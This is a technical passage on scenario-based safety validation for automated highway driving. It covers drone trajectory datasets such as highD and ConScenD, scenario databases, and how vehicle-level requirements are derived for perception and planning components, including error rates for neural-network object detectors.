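where *d* is the gap and *v*<sub>ch</sub> the speed of the challenger, here the car cutting in. At the lane marking, the time headway is 0.9 seconds and the time to collision 4.5 seconds. The partners developed these algorithms together, so a recording gives the same values whichever company supplies it.

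The fourth step is to estimate how likely each moment of the recording is to belong to each scenario class. In the example, the likelihood of "slower vehicle cuts in" would rise as the car drifts towards the marking. Once the car has settled in the middle lane, "slower vehicle ahead" would become more likely. All later statistics depend on this step because it determines what counts as a cut-in, but it was one of the less successful parts of the project. According to Continental Teves, when the partners tried out the results in their own companies, they tended to rate the metric for assigning scenarios negatively. They rated the minimal data set well, and every company managed to convert its data.

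In the fifth step, software extracts the stretch containing the cut-in and summarises it in a few indicators, such as the shortest time to collision. Accident and simulator data go through this step too, even if they arrive as short clips, so that the same rules apply to all sources.

The sixth step groups the clips into logical scenarios. Each clip adds one value to each parameter's distribution, here 100 km/h for the ego vehicle, 80 km/h for the challenger and 35 m for the gap at the start. A thousand clips are enough to see how often drivers cut in with less than 10 m to spare. The process also reduces hours of camera and lidar recordings to a few histograms.

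The last step selects scenarios and parameter combinations that match the use case and turns them into test specifications. It adds the three ratings that experts use in a hazard analysis: how often the scenario occurs, how severe the harm could be and how well a human driver could control it. The result is an OpenSCENARIO file, which most traffic simulators can read directly but a proving ground has to convert into commands for robot-driven vehicles. *Data driven Safety Assurance for Automated Driving*, a talk from fka (Zlocki, 2019), presented a scenario in which a slower car cuts in, which engineers could reproduce both in simulation and on a proving ground.

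### What each source records and misses

Zlocki judges sources by whether they describe a scenario completely, show how often it occurs and show how well people handle it. No source does well on all three.

| Source | Records well | Misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Test car with full sensor set | Surroundings on all sides, on almost any road and in almost any weather | Natural behaviour, since other drivers notice the sensors; hidden vehicles |
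| Field trial with ordinary cars | Long periods of everyday driving; human performance | Often everything except the view ahead; hidden vehicles |
| Accident records | Cases in which human drivers failed | Near misses and successful reactions; details that nobody can reconstruct afterwards |
| Driving simulator | Human reactions, including confusion about who is driving | How often the situation occurs |
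| Roadside sensors | Accurate movements on one stretch of road | Other places; natural behaviour, if drivers take the sensors for speed cameras |
| Drone | All vehicles on one stretch, behaving naturally | Night, wind and bad weather; anything longer than the stretch |

The sources therefore have to complement each other. Accident records can contain a hundred crashes after cut-ins, but they don't include the total number of cut-ins. Traffic recordings can supply that number, although they rarely contain a crash. In a simulator, researchers can repeat one dangerous cut-in with fifty drivers to find out how many avoid the collision.

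Even a large set of recordings can miss vehicles that matter to a scenario if the sensors have a limited view. In euroFOT, a European field trial that ended in 2012, about 1,200 drivers covered more than 35 million km in cars with a forward-facing radar and camera. These sensors can record a vehicle that cuts in ahead, but not one following so closely that hard braking would be risky.

### The highD recordings

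For *The highD Dataset* (2018), Krajewski, Bock and colleagues filmed motorways near Cologne with a consumer drone to capture all the vehicles without influencing them. The drone flew beside the road, high enough that drivers would hardly notice it. Its camera took 25 pictures a second of a stretch about 420 m long, with each pixel covering about 10 by 10 cm of road.

A neural network marked the pixels belonging to vehicles. Other software then drew a box around each vehicle, linked the boxes from frame to frame and smoothed the resulting tracks. People only had to label the fixed objects, such as lane markings and signs. The 60 recordings, made at six sites in 2017 and 2018, last 16.5 hours in total and show about 90,000 cars and 20,000 trucks. On average, 27 vehicles were in view at once. A single measuring car would need about 450 hours to cover the same 45,000 km, but it could follow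 an event for longer than the 13.6 seconds that a vehicle is typically visible to the drone.

Vehicles changed lanes more than 11,000 times, and 5,600 of these lane changes were completely in view. Krajewski and colleagues described each of the 5,600 by five parameters: its duration, the speed at the start and end, and the distance from the lane marking at the start and end. They assumed that the vehicle has no sideways speed or acceleration at either end. With a polynomial of degree five, this leaves only one possible path between the sideways positions *y*<sub>0</sub> and *y*<sub>1</sub>:

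$$y(t) = y_0 + (y_1 - y_0)\,(10s^3 - 15s^4 + 6s^5), \qquad s = t/T$$

where *T* is the duration. The car in the example would cross the marking halfway through a lane change of 3.6 seconds if it started and ended equally far from the marking.

The researchers then looked at the lane changes from the position of the following vehicle, as if it were automated, and found 850 cut-ins from the right. They analysed the time headway at the moment the vehicle cutting in entered the lane and how it varied with the following vehicle's speed.

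The 850 cut-ins in 45,000 km amount to one every 53 km, but the count leaves out lane changes that were only partly in view. If the same share of these were cut-ins, the true rate would be about one every 27 km, and the published number would underestimate exposure by about half.

### Why a recording cannot simply be replayed

During the cut-in, the test car measured its distance to the other vehicle. If a simulator replays the recording with the highway chauffeur in place of the test car and keeps the other vehicle at those distances, the chauffeur cannot change the gap, however it drives.

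Suppose the human driver waited one second and then braked at 2 m/s² for two seconds, while the chauffeur brakes equally hard from the start. After three seconds, the chauffeur is 5 m further back than the test car was. In a replay of relative distances, the other vehicle would also be 5 m further back, so the timing of the chauffeur's reaction would not change the gap between them.

Pütz and colleagues therefore convert the relative distances into absolute trajectories of the surrounding traffic. Along the road, the other vehicle's position is

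$$x_{\text{ch}}(t) = x_{\text{rec}}(t) + d(t)$$

where *x*<sub>rec</sub> is the position of the car that made the recording. The other vehicle now moves independently of the chauffeur, which can brake early and gain 5 m or brake late and hit it. A drone records absolute positions from the outset, so its data do not need this conversion.

Independent motion creates a new problem because the recorded drivers cannot react to the chauffeur. A car that followed the test car closely would drive into the chauffeur if the chauffeur braked earlier than the test car had. The driver who cut in presumably checked the gap first, but the simulated driver moves over even if the chauffeur arrives a second earlier, perhaps into a space that no real driver would have chosen. If the chauffeur arrives much later, the cut-in happens too far ahead to test anything.

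### ConScenD and the UN lane-keeping rule

Tenbrock, König and colleagues (2021), in *The ConScenD Dataset*, handled the timing by triggering the manoeuvre at a set distance. They wanted to supply realistic values for tests under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, a form of Level 3 driving then limited to 60 km/h. The regulation requires six groups of tests, including cut-ins, but lets the manufacturer and the testing organisation choose the parameter values. An earlier set of 15 executable scenarios for the regulation had only one set of values per scenario.

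The researchers searched the highD tracks for suitable events from the viewpoint of every vehicle. They discarded events that were not completely in view or in which the ego vehicle started at more than 70 km/h. They counted braking by the vehicle ahead only if it decelerated at 2 m/s² or more, to exclude ordinary speed adjustments. This left 136 cut-ins and 38 braking events. They reported more than 340 scenarios in total, presumably including vehicles swerving within their lane, which they also detected.

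In the simulation, the system under test has five seconds to settle before the manoeuvre starts. The initial gap therefore has to be

$$d_0 = d_{\text{trigger}} + (v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{ch}}) \cdot 5\ \text{s}$$

In the example, this gives 63 m, which shrinks to 35 m in five seconds if both vehicles keep their speeds. A system that drives slightly slower still faces a cut-in at 35 m, but later. If it slows to 80 km/h before the gap reaches 35 m, the other car never moves over, and the tester may record a pass for a cut-in that did not happen.

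The simulated motion also differs somewhat from the recording. In esmini, a simple scenario player, the sideways position in the cut-ins deviated from the recording by 0.40 m on average (root mean square error), and the simulated lane changes were slightly gentler. In the braking scenarios, speed deviated by 4.49 km/h on average, mainly because some drivers had braked in stages while the simulation used one smooth curve. These deviations matter most when the margin for avoiding a collision is small, since a system could avoid one in the smooth simulated manoeuvre but not in the more abrupt recorded manoeuvre.

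### Missing places, false truth and rare dangers

The highD recordings were made between 8 am and 5 pm in sunny, windless weather, on roads with two or three lanes in each direction. Developers can use them to measure how fast people drive in good conditions, but not to find out whether drivers leave more space in the rain. Combining the sunny-day speeds with rainfall from weather records would produce data that looks real but doesn't represent how anyone drives in the rain. Traffic jams are also scarce in highD. Tenbrock and colleagues found hardly any stationary vehicles, and no case of a vehicle ahead braking to a standstill.

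Because the stretch of road is short, keeping only complete manoeuvres also overrepresents quick lane changes. Of the lane changes that begin along a 420 m stretch, about 76% of those that take 100 m are completely in view, but only about 40% of those that take 250 m. Analysts can correct for this by giving longer manoeuvres more weight, unless a manoeuvre is longer than the stretch.

Errors in the recorded positions can make safe traffic look dangerous. Before highD, researchers often used NGSIM, a set of American recordings made in 2005 and 2006 with cameras on tall buildings. Its software sometimes assigned two vehicles driving side by side to the same lane, so that one overtaking the other looked like a collision. A program searching for the most critical scenarios would rank these errors highest.

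The highD positions are much more accurate. Krajewski and colleagues report an average error below 3 cm in each direction compared with hand-drawn labels, while ika's *highD Dataset* page gives less than 10 cm as typical. But the labels were drawn on the same pictures, so comparing positions with them cannot reveal errors in the pictures themselves. Even small position errors matter when software uses changes in position to calculate acceleration. If the positions in successive pictures had independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 cm, calculating acceleration directly from three pictures would give an error of about 46 m/s², several times the hardest possible braking. The researchers smooth out this noise by assuming that acceleration changes little from one picture to the next. This may also flatten brief, hard braking that a tester would want to find.

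Dangerous events are rare even in good data. ConScenD contains eight cut-ins that start at less than 5 m, but its hardest braking is 3.3 m/s², compared with 6 m/s² in the regulation. Harder braking occurs in highD, but mostly at higher speeds that the filter removed. The absence of such braking among 38 events is weak evidence that it is rare at low speed, because even if 7% of the relevant braking events reached 6 m/s², a sample of 38 would contain none about 6% of the time. Continental's experts asked the PEGASUS partners how they planned to estimate exposure and criticality when data were missing.

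### Today's databases and their access terms

Recordings from more places would reduce several of these problems, and the Aachen group has continued to make them. The exiD recordings cover motorway entries and exits, where the highway chauffeur must handle merging traffic. According to Tactics2D's *exiD (LevelX)* page, four of the seven sites have no speed limit. Connected Automated Driving's *Drone dataset of naturalistic road user trajectories from intersections* describes inD, which adds pedestrians and cyclists in the city.

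| Data set | Traffic | Size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD | Motorway, six sites | 16.5 hours, 110,000 vehicles | Free for non-commercial use |
| exiD | Motorway entries and exits, seven sites | More than 16 hours, 92 recordings | Free for non-commercial use, on application |
| inD | Urban intersections, four sites | 10 hours; over 8,400 vehicles, 2,400 bicycles and 3,300 pedestrians | Free non-commercial licence, on application |

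A manufacturer needs commercial terms, and fka sells trajectories, scenario detection and finished scenario sets under the name levelXdata. ASAM's *Product Directory* lists these along with digital maps for simulation.

VVM split the PEGASUS database into a scenario database and a perception database. *From safety argumentation to an assurance framework* (Mosebach, 2022) shows both, with a common data format, OMEGA, for motorway sections, intersections and roundabouts. ika's *V&V Methods* page explains that the sensor data allow focused checks of a vehicle's sensors. The black-box tests in PEGASUS did not allow such checks.

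Other countries have their own collections. Japan's SAKURA project used motorway data to find realistic parameter ranges for its traffic disturbances. In France, ADScene builds on the national projects MOOVE and MOSAR. The Dutch research organisation TNO extracts scenarios for StreetWise from the sensor data of moving cars, and the University of Warwick's Safety Pool collects scenarios from many organisations.

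A shared scenario database raises legal as well as technical questions. *Entwicklung eines Konzepts und Lastenhefts für eine Szenariendatenbank*, a German study on designing such a database for research, found no concrete rules for its IT security and no legal form designed for research partnerships. It recommended protecting the authenticity and confidentiality of the data from the start to limit liability and criminal risks.

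### One query for several databases

With the SUNRISE framework, a user could use one query to search all the connected databases for cut-ins on three-lane motorways in rain, while the owners keep their scenarios. The framework relies on ASAM standards, including OpenODD to describe the conditions and OpenSCENARIO to describe the events, so that scenarios from different sources work with the same tools.

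*Safety Validation of Connected Autonomous Driving Systems in Urban Intersections* (2026), from the French research institute VEDECOM, applied the framework to a car that receives information from traffic lights and roadside sensors. The institute's own experts supplied the five scenarios, so the study is evidence that the framework can organise tests, but not that a shared query finds the right scenarios.

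Such a query can work only if the databases use the same definition for each label. Krajewski and colleagues measure the time headway of a cut-in when the vehicle enters the new lane, while Tenbrock and colleagues measure it when the vehicle starts to move sideways. For the car in the example, the two definitions give headways of 0.9 and 1.3 seconds. A search for cut-ins with a headway below one second would therefore find the car in only one of the databases, although both groups worked with the same recordings.

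Class names cause similar trouble. The BASt catalogue has a class for approaching a traffic jam, but in the PEGASUS scheme the same event is a slower vehicle ahead, so a search for jams would miss it. Errors can occur even with a common file format. Tenbrock and colleagues found that esmini and the simulator CARLA interpreted relative lane numbers in opposite ways, so without a correction, a car meant to cut in from the right would start on the left.

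Pooling can also cause double counting. ConScenD and the BASt scenarios both come from highD, so a user who combined them would count one driver's cut-in twice and overstate how often cut-ins happen. To prevent this, each scenario has to include a reference to its original recording.

Converters can reconcile different definitions as long as the original trajectories are available. If a database has kept only the distribution of headways measured as cars crossed the lane marking, a converter cannot recover the headways at the moment the cars began to move over.

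## Deriving requirements for perception and planning

Engineers cannot build a camera or write planning software from scenarios alone, even with a database of thousands of cut-ins and approaches to traffic jams. They need to know how far away the camera must recognise a stationary car, or how fast the planner may let the car enter a bend. PEGASUS tested the highway chauffeur as a black box, so its pass criteria applied to the whole vehicle. Turning them into requirements for individual components takes more steps, and the step to a neural network that recognises objects in images is the least reliable.

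### From an ODD attribute to a component

Suppose an ODD permits wet motorways and speeds up to 130 km/h. Engineers cannot test a component directly against either attribute, so they choose a scenario in which both matter, such as approaching the tail of a traffic jam, and specify that the vehicle must slow down without hitting the last vehicle. They then divide this task among the components. Perception (the sensors and the software that interprets their data) has to report the last vehicle from at least a certain distance away, the planner has to respond within a certain time, and the brakes have to deliver a certain deceleration.

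Shinde and colleagues fill in the middle of this chain by setting separate thresholds for each pairing of a behaviour with ODD conditions. In their example, the ego vehicle changes lanes at night in the rain, on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.6, while another vehicle cuts into the target lane with a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Darkness and rain raise the minimum acceptable time to collision by an illustrative 20%. The measures come from SAE J3237, a recommended practice that classifies them by how much access to the system they require. A tester can measure a safety distance violation from outside the car, but needs the system's internal data to measure how often it misjudges the distance to an object. Checking a perception requirement usually takes such internal data.

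VVM put a "capability layer" between the ODD and the technical design, as the overview by Galbas and colleagues shows. At this level, engineers can require the car to recognise a stationary vehicle ahead before deciding whether radar, lidar or a camera will do it.

Neurohr and colleagues list four things to check in derived requirements: whether each one matches the actual need, whether together they cover every safety goal, whether they contradict each other, and whether they are useful. Any requirement that engineers want to test in simulation must also be measurable there. "Recognise the jam early enough" is not measurable because it specifies no distance.

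### The traffic jam in numbers

All the values in this calculation are illustrative. The ego vehicle travels at 130 km/h and can brake at 4 m/s², roughly what a wet road allows. Half a second passes between the moment perception reports the last vehicle and the moment the brakes take effect. The jam keeps a constant speed and swerving is not an option. Perception then has to report the last vehicle at a distance of at least

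$$d = \Delta v\, t_r + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2a}, \qquad \Delta v = v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{jam}}$$

where *t*<sub>r</sub> is the delay and *a* the deceleration. For a stationary tail, this comes to 18 m of delay and 163 m of braking, or 181 m. If the tail is moving at 30 km/h, the ego vehicle only has to slow to that speed, and 110 m is enough. Perception therefore also has to measure the jam's speed. If it reports a stationary jam as moving at 30 km/h, the planner may start to brake 71 m too late. Neither distance includes a safety margin, so the car would stop with its bumper against the last vehicle.

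The bend adds a limit that better sensors cannot remove. Suppose a solid barrier stands a distance *m* inside the path of the ego vehicle, which follows a curve of radius *R*. The longest line of sight that just touches the barrier is a chord of the curve, and by Pythagoras its length *S* satisfies

$$\left(\frac{S}{2}\right)^2 + (R-m)^2 = R^2, \quad \text{so} \quad S^2 \approx 8Rm$$

With a radius of 600 m and a barrier 5 m inside the path, the view ends after about 155 m. No sensor on the car can see the stationary tail at 181 m, so the planner has to take over part of the task by driving slowly enough to stop within the visible distance:

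$$v_{\max} = -a\,t_r + \sqrt{(a\,t_r)^2 + 2aS}$$

This gives about 120 km/h. In the jam example, the radius ranges from 600 to 900 m. Above about 820 m, the car can see the full 181 m and may keep driving at 130 km/h. The planner therefore needs information on the curve's radius and what stands beside the curve, either from a map or from its own estimate of the visible distance.

| Situation at the tail of the jam | Perception reports the tail by | Maximum speed for the planner |
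|---|---|---|
| Clear view, stationary | 181 m | 130 km/h |
| Clear view, moving at 30 km/h | 110 m | 130 km/h |
| 600 m bend with barrier, stationary | 155 m, as soon as it is visible | 120 km/h |
| 900 m bend with barrier, stationary | 181 m of the 190 m visible | 130 km/h |

The planner cannot determine whether an unseen jam is moving, so it has to slow down for every such bend. If the 100 km/h sign is far enough before the bend, obeying the limit is enough, since a car at that speed can stop within 110 m.

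### Which collisions the requirement should count

The logical scenario also includes a distance of only 50 m. At 130 km/h, the ego vehicle travels 18 m before the brakes take effect. To stop in the remaining 32 m, it would have to brake at about 20 m/s², roughly twice what good tyres can achieve on a dry road. At the assumed 4 m/s², it would still hit a stationary vehicle at 117 km/h. With the delay, more than one in six random draws from the logical scenario require braking harder than 4 m/s².

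Every car would therefore fail a requirement to avoid all collisions. A requirement to avoid only physically avoidable collisions would be too lenient, because a car could pass even if its own speed had made the collision unavoidable. For example, a car that enters the 600 m bend at 130 km/h detects the stationary jam at 155 m, too late to stop at that speed. The requirement should start to apply before the jam comes into view, while the planner is still choosing the car's speed.

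Other short distances are not caused by the ego vehicle, for example when a van 50 m ahead changes lanes and reveals the jam. To be sure of avoiding a collision by braking alone, the highway chauffeur would have to follow every van at about 180 m, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Physics can only identify such cases, so the requirement has to specify how much of this risk is acceptable, which takes data on how often vans change lanes this way.

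### Testing the driving task in layers

Requirements on single components also let engineers test the components separately. Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Functional decomposition*, estimated how many tests this would save for a motorway function like the highway chauffeur. They divide the driving task into six functional layers, based on an earlier breakdown of what human drivers do. These layers are stages of processing, unlike the six layers that describe the road and its surroundings. Layers 0 to 2 cover perception, including detecting and classifying objects. Layer 3 predicts how the objects will move, Layer 4 plans the manoeuvre, and Layer 5 carries it out.

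To set pass criteria for each layer, engineers start from a failure of the whole system, such as a physically avoidable collision, and trace it back through a fault tree, a diagram of the partial failures that could lead to it. For example, the car may hit the last vehicle in a traffic jam because it detected that vehicle too late, classified it as something harmless, expected it to drive on, planned to brake too gently or braked less than planned. From each of these possible failures, engineers derive a criterion that they can check at the output of one layer.

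Testing subsystems separately saves effort in three ways. Most parameters affect only some layers, so a tester can vary the sun's position in perception tests and leave it out of planning tests. Simpler subsystems should also need less thorough testing, since fewer conditions have to coincide to make them fail. One set of perception tests can also serve several similar scenarios, because the sun blinds a camera in the same way during a cut-in and during an approach to a traffic jam.

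Amersbach and Winner calculated the effect for nine scenarios, including the approach to the end of a traffic jam. They measured thoroughness by how many parameters the tests combine. With 3-wise coverage, for example, every combination of values of any three parameters occurs in at least one test.

| Coverage | Tests of the whole system | Tests of the separate layers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
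| 3-wise | 6.8 million | 50,000 | about 130-fold |
| 10-wise | 670 trillion | 31 trillion | about 20-fold |

Most of the reduction in tests depends on the assumption that each layer can be tested less thoroughly, for which Amersbach and Winner had no data from automated vehicles. Leaving out irrelevant parameters and sharing perception tests each roughly halve the number of tests at some levels of coverage but increase it at others. Amersbach and Winner call their choice of parameters and step sizes slightly arbitrary. Amersbach developed the method further in a doctoral thesis, *Functional Decomposition Approach* (2020), which puts the possible reduction at up to two orders of magnitude and confirms that it depends strongly on these choices.

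The method also assumes that the layers are independent and that their interfaces carry all relevant information. Testing the planner with a perfect list of objects does not show how it responds when a vehicle repeatedly disappears from the list. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes highway-following runs in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds and the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. For the car approaching the jam, this delay would raise the necessary distance from 181 to 203 m. In the highway-following runs, perception had already recovered by the time braking started, so a test of either component alone could easily miss the problem.

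Later layers can also affect earlier ones. Hard braking tips the car forward and changes the camera's view, and a higher speed leaves the camera less time to recognise an object. Amersbach and Winner acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that testing the layers separately can fully replace testing the complete system. Separate tests seem most useful for finding faults early and locating their cause, alongside enough tests of the whole car to check the interfaces.

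### What scenario parameters leave out of an image

According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), neither PEGASUS nor VVM dealt in detail with the safety argument for software that learns from data. In 2019, Steininger likewise listed proof of safety for AI among the remaining tasks. This is a large gap, because perception relies heavily on neural networks. Developers train these networks on images in which people or software have marked the vehicles and pedestrians, instead of writing rules for what a vehicle looks like.

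The ten parameters of the traffic jam example describe much of the planner's input, because the planner works with positions and speeds, but they describe very little of what the camera records. Two images of a jam 200 m away in 2 mm/h of rain can differ in the colour of the last vehicle, its brake lights, the height of the sun, the spray and the dirt on the lens. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels consists of about 6.2 million numbers, and the ten parameters leave nearly all of them undetermined.

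Testers also cannot interpolate between perception tests as they can between planning tests. If a planner brakes in time at 100 and at 110 km/h, it will probably do so at 105 km/h. Neurohr and colleagues point out that scenario-based testing often relies on such smoothness, but that testers cannot safely assume it for machine learning, because a minor change in the input can make a network misclassify an object. A network that recognises the last vehicle at 2 and at 3 mm/h of rain may still miss it at 2.5 mm/h, perhaps because of a reflection unrelated to the amount of rain.

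Engineers can translate some requirements into image terms. If a camera with a 60° field of view is 1,920 pixels wide, a car 1.8 m wide takes up about 27 pixels at 110 m and 17 pixels at 181 m. The network for the highway chauffeur therefore has to recognise vehicles only 17 pixels wide, and a high score on images of nearby cars is poor evidence that it can. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes how the ODD of a camera system that helps aircraft land can be similarly refined into image characteristics. It also finds that the limits of the ODD and the limits at the image level do not always match. A timber truck on a dry motorway, for example, may be well inside the ODD and still look unlike anything in the training data.

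### Adding triggering conditions

A triggering condition is a circumstance that makes a system without faults behave dangerously, such as low sun blinding a camera. Engineers add these conditions to a traffic scenario to test perception. For example, when the scenario is a car approaching a traffic jam, they keep the speeds and distances the same but place the sun just above the last vehicle.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, show how to include such conditions in a requirement. They separate the circumstances that make a perception error dangerous, here the approach to a jam, from those that only make the error more likely. If *M* is a dangerous sequence of errors, *H* the traffic scenario and *C*<sub>j</sub> a set of conditions that do not overlap, including "none of these", then

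$$P(M \mid H) = \sum_j P(M \mid H, C_j)\, P(C_j \mid H)$$

With invented numbers, the calculation for the jam could look like this:

| Condition | Share of approaches | Chance of a dangerous sequence | Contribution per million approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| Heavy spray | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| Neither | 93% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 |

Low sun accounts for about three quarters of the risk here, although it occurs in only one approach in fifty. A single error rate for all conditions would not show this. Salay and colleagues suggest taking the share of each condition from sources such as weather services and, for vehicle colours, sales statistics. But these figures describe driving in general, and the formula needs the share among approaches to a jam. Jams often form in the rush hour, when the winter sun is low, so the general figure for low sun could be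 too small.

To find triggering conditions, Salay and colleagues recommend applying guide words to each stage of image processing to work out how something could disturb it. For their lidar models, VVM and SET Level traced each error back through a chain of causes. In an example from Galbas and colleagues, the lidar misses a vehicle because particles in the air absorb so much light that the sensor cannot distinguish the reflection from noise.

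Experts then score each chain from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs in the ODD and for its effect on the driving system. Absorption by particles scored 8 and 9, for a total of 17, and poor reflection from parts of the vehicle scored 9 and 4, for a total of 13. The total is useful for deciding which chains to work on first, but it is a poor measure of risk, because a very rare chain with the worst possible effect would get 11 points and rank below both of these.

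### KI Absicherung and the pedestrian detector

The German research project KI Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI") ran from 2019 to 2022 and covered the part that PEGASUS and VVM had left out. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* describes its goal as a stringent and provable safety argument for AI-based driving functions. The partners chose pedestrian detection as their example. They generated artificial street scenes, in which every pedestrian's exact position is known, and developed metrics for particular weaknesses of neural networks. They then linked these metrics, and measures to counter the weaknesses, to claims in a safety argument.

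Artificial scenes let researchers change a pedestrian's clothing while keeping everything else the same, which is hardly possible on a real street. The results apply to real cameras only to the extent that the network responds to real and artificial images in the same way.

Pedestrian detection also shows why a common quality measure can be the wrong requirement. Salay and colleagues cite a study that starts from the rule that the car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing and derives the requirement that perception locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. But detectors are usually scored by how well a predicted box overlaps the true one. If a pedestrian is 50 cm wide and the predicted box is 10 cm too far from the car's path, the boxes share 40 cm out of a combined 60 cm, an overlap of 67%, which many benchmarks count as correct. A box 10 cm too close to the path would have the same overlap, but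 only the box that is too far away makes the pedestrian seem safer than they are.

In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) addressed this problem by tying the measure of localisation to the safety goal and adding a conservative processing step after the detector. In the example, a step that widened every box by 20% on each side would cover the missing 10 cm. When they translated their argument for this step into formal logic, a theorem prover revealed that some claims were missing. The informal version had looked complete, which is a good reason to write such derivations formally.

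A safe function needs more than a good detector. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake that uses a learned detector and runs in a simulator. Its 34 artefacts of evidence cover the braking function as well as the detector. The highway chauffeur performs far more tasks than this emergency brake, and no driver supervises it.

### Error rates for a sequence of images

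The car takes many images of the jam as it approaches, so missing the last vehicle in one of them is usually harmless. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, calculates how many misses a system can tolerate, using an example from aviation. A camera system warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. It is allowed to fail to confirm the sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The system confirms a sign if its network finds it in at least six of the 12 images it examines.

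The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign seven times or more. If each image has the same miss probability *p* and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

A miss rate of 10% gives 0.5 failures in 10,000, and the limit of 2 in 10,000 corresponds to a miss rate of about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. To measure the rate to within 1.2 percentage points, half of that margin, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error, a tester needs 26,393 independent images. This figure is cautious because the inequality used to calculate it holds for any distribution of the data.

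A looser requirement on the network can mean a stricter one on the planner, because collecting several images takes time. At ten images per second, 12 images take 1.2 seconds, in which the highway chauffeur covers 43 m at 130 km/h. The camera would therefore have to start capturing the stationary tail at 224 m rather than 181 m. In the 600 m bend, where the view ends at 155 m, the planner would have to slow the car to about 105 km/h instead of 120 km/h.

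The bigger problem is the assumption that the misses are independent. Successive images show almost the same scene, so their misses are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. He argues that the calculation may still set the requirements, as long as testers check them on realistic sequences. This works only if they check the failure rate for whole sequences as well as the miss rate per image. Suppose one sign in ten is so faded that the network misses it in every image, and the network always finds the others. The miss rate per image is exactly 10%, as required, but the system fails at one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

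Checking whole sequences takes much more data. To show with 95% confidence that at most 2 approaches in 10,000 fail, a tester needs about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure, and twelve images of the same sign count as one approach.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a case closer to the jam, with a stopped car ahead. The tracking software, which follows objects from image to image, loses the car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent, each with a probability of 10%, 14 in a row would have a probability of 10<sup>−14</sup>. If instead one vehicle in 1,000 has a surface that makes the network miss it in 90% of images, the overall miss rate rises only from 10% to 10.08%, but the chance of missing the last vehicle 14 times in a row rises to about 2 in 10,000.

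Salay and colleagues therefore let the calculation depend on the cause of the error. They treat errors caused by rain as independent from one image to the next, but not errors caused by a vehicle's surface, because the surface stays the same throughout the approach. Even for rain, that assumption may be optimistic, since a truck's spray can hide the same vehicle for several seconds.

Other work specifies how perception has to develop over time. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) requires detection confidence to reach 0.75 by the time the car is at its stopping distance, 25.55 m in this case. In heavy rain with a partly hidden object, confidence was only about 0.05 at that point. On a rainy night, it rose and then fell again, which the method also counts as a failure because a planner cannot rely on such a signal. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous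 Vehicles* (2025), which inserts perception errors into a driving system, likewise finds that the harm depends strongly on when an error occurs and how long it lasts.

Many perception errors make no difference to the car's safety. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake or swerve to avoid it, and a phantom object by how much speed the car would lose in response. In two large public data sets, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds. A network could therefore halve its errors without making the car any safer, if it eliminated only harmless ones.

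Separate limits for missed and phantom objects are also necessary because developers can usually reduce one by allowing more of the other. A network that reports every faint shape will rarely miss the jam, but it may make the car brake hard when the road ahead is empty and a truck is close behind. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their measures to find errors worth studying, but not to replace tests in which the car reacts to what it perceives.

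### Specifying the data

An error rate applies only to the kind of data it was measured on, so the requirements need to specify the data too. *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2018) proposed a table of conditions, with a share of the test data and a required performance for each. In its example, 40% of the images show fine weather by day and 10% show rain at night. The network has to recognise 90% of pedestrians in the first group and 85% in the second. The numbers only illustrate the format, but they show how "day and night, in normal weather" can become a testable requirement.

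Kuwajima and colleagues want the test data to match the conditions in which the car will drive. This makes the overall result realistic but leaves few images of rare conditions. Among Pai's 26,393 images, low sun, with its 2% share in the invented example, would appear in only about 530. By the same formula, a tester could measure the miss rate in low sun only to within about 8.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the full set. It makes more sense to collect enough images for each important condition and weight the results afterwards by how often the condition occurs. The training data need not match real traffic, because their purpose is to improve the network, so developers can include as many distant vehicles in low sun as they find useful.

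Recent work derives data requirements directly from the ODD. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) starts with the scenarios that an urban data set should contain, identifies gaps in existing data sets, and plans new recordings to fill them. It adds the vehicle and its sensors to the six-layer model. A network trained on images from passenger cars may do worse on images from another viewpoint, so a new viewpoint can require new data even for the same street in the same weather. Where recordings lack labels for weather or road type, the method can add them from public weather and map services, with some loss of accuracy.

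*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) looks for a way to choose test cases that cover an AI system's whole operational design domain (ODD). Car makers often do this with classification trees, which divide each input into classes and combine the classes. The paper considers an ODD too complex for a tree and calls for more general models. Probabilities would also show how often conditions such as rain and spray occur together, which a tree does not show.

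### Whether the component requirement follows

Salay and colleagues illustrate the gap between vehicle-level and component-level claims with two examples from an earlier template for safety arguments. One is that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that a network correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template does not show how the network's accuracy affects the crash rate.

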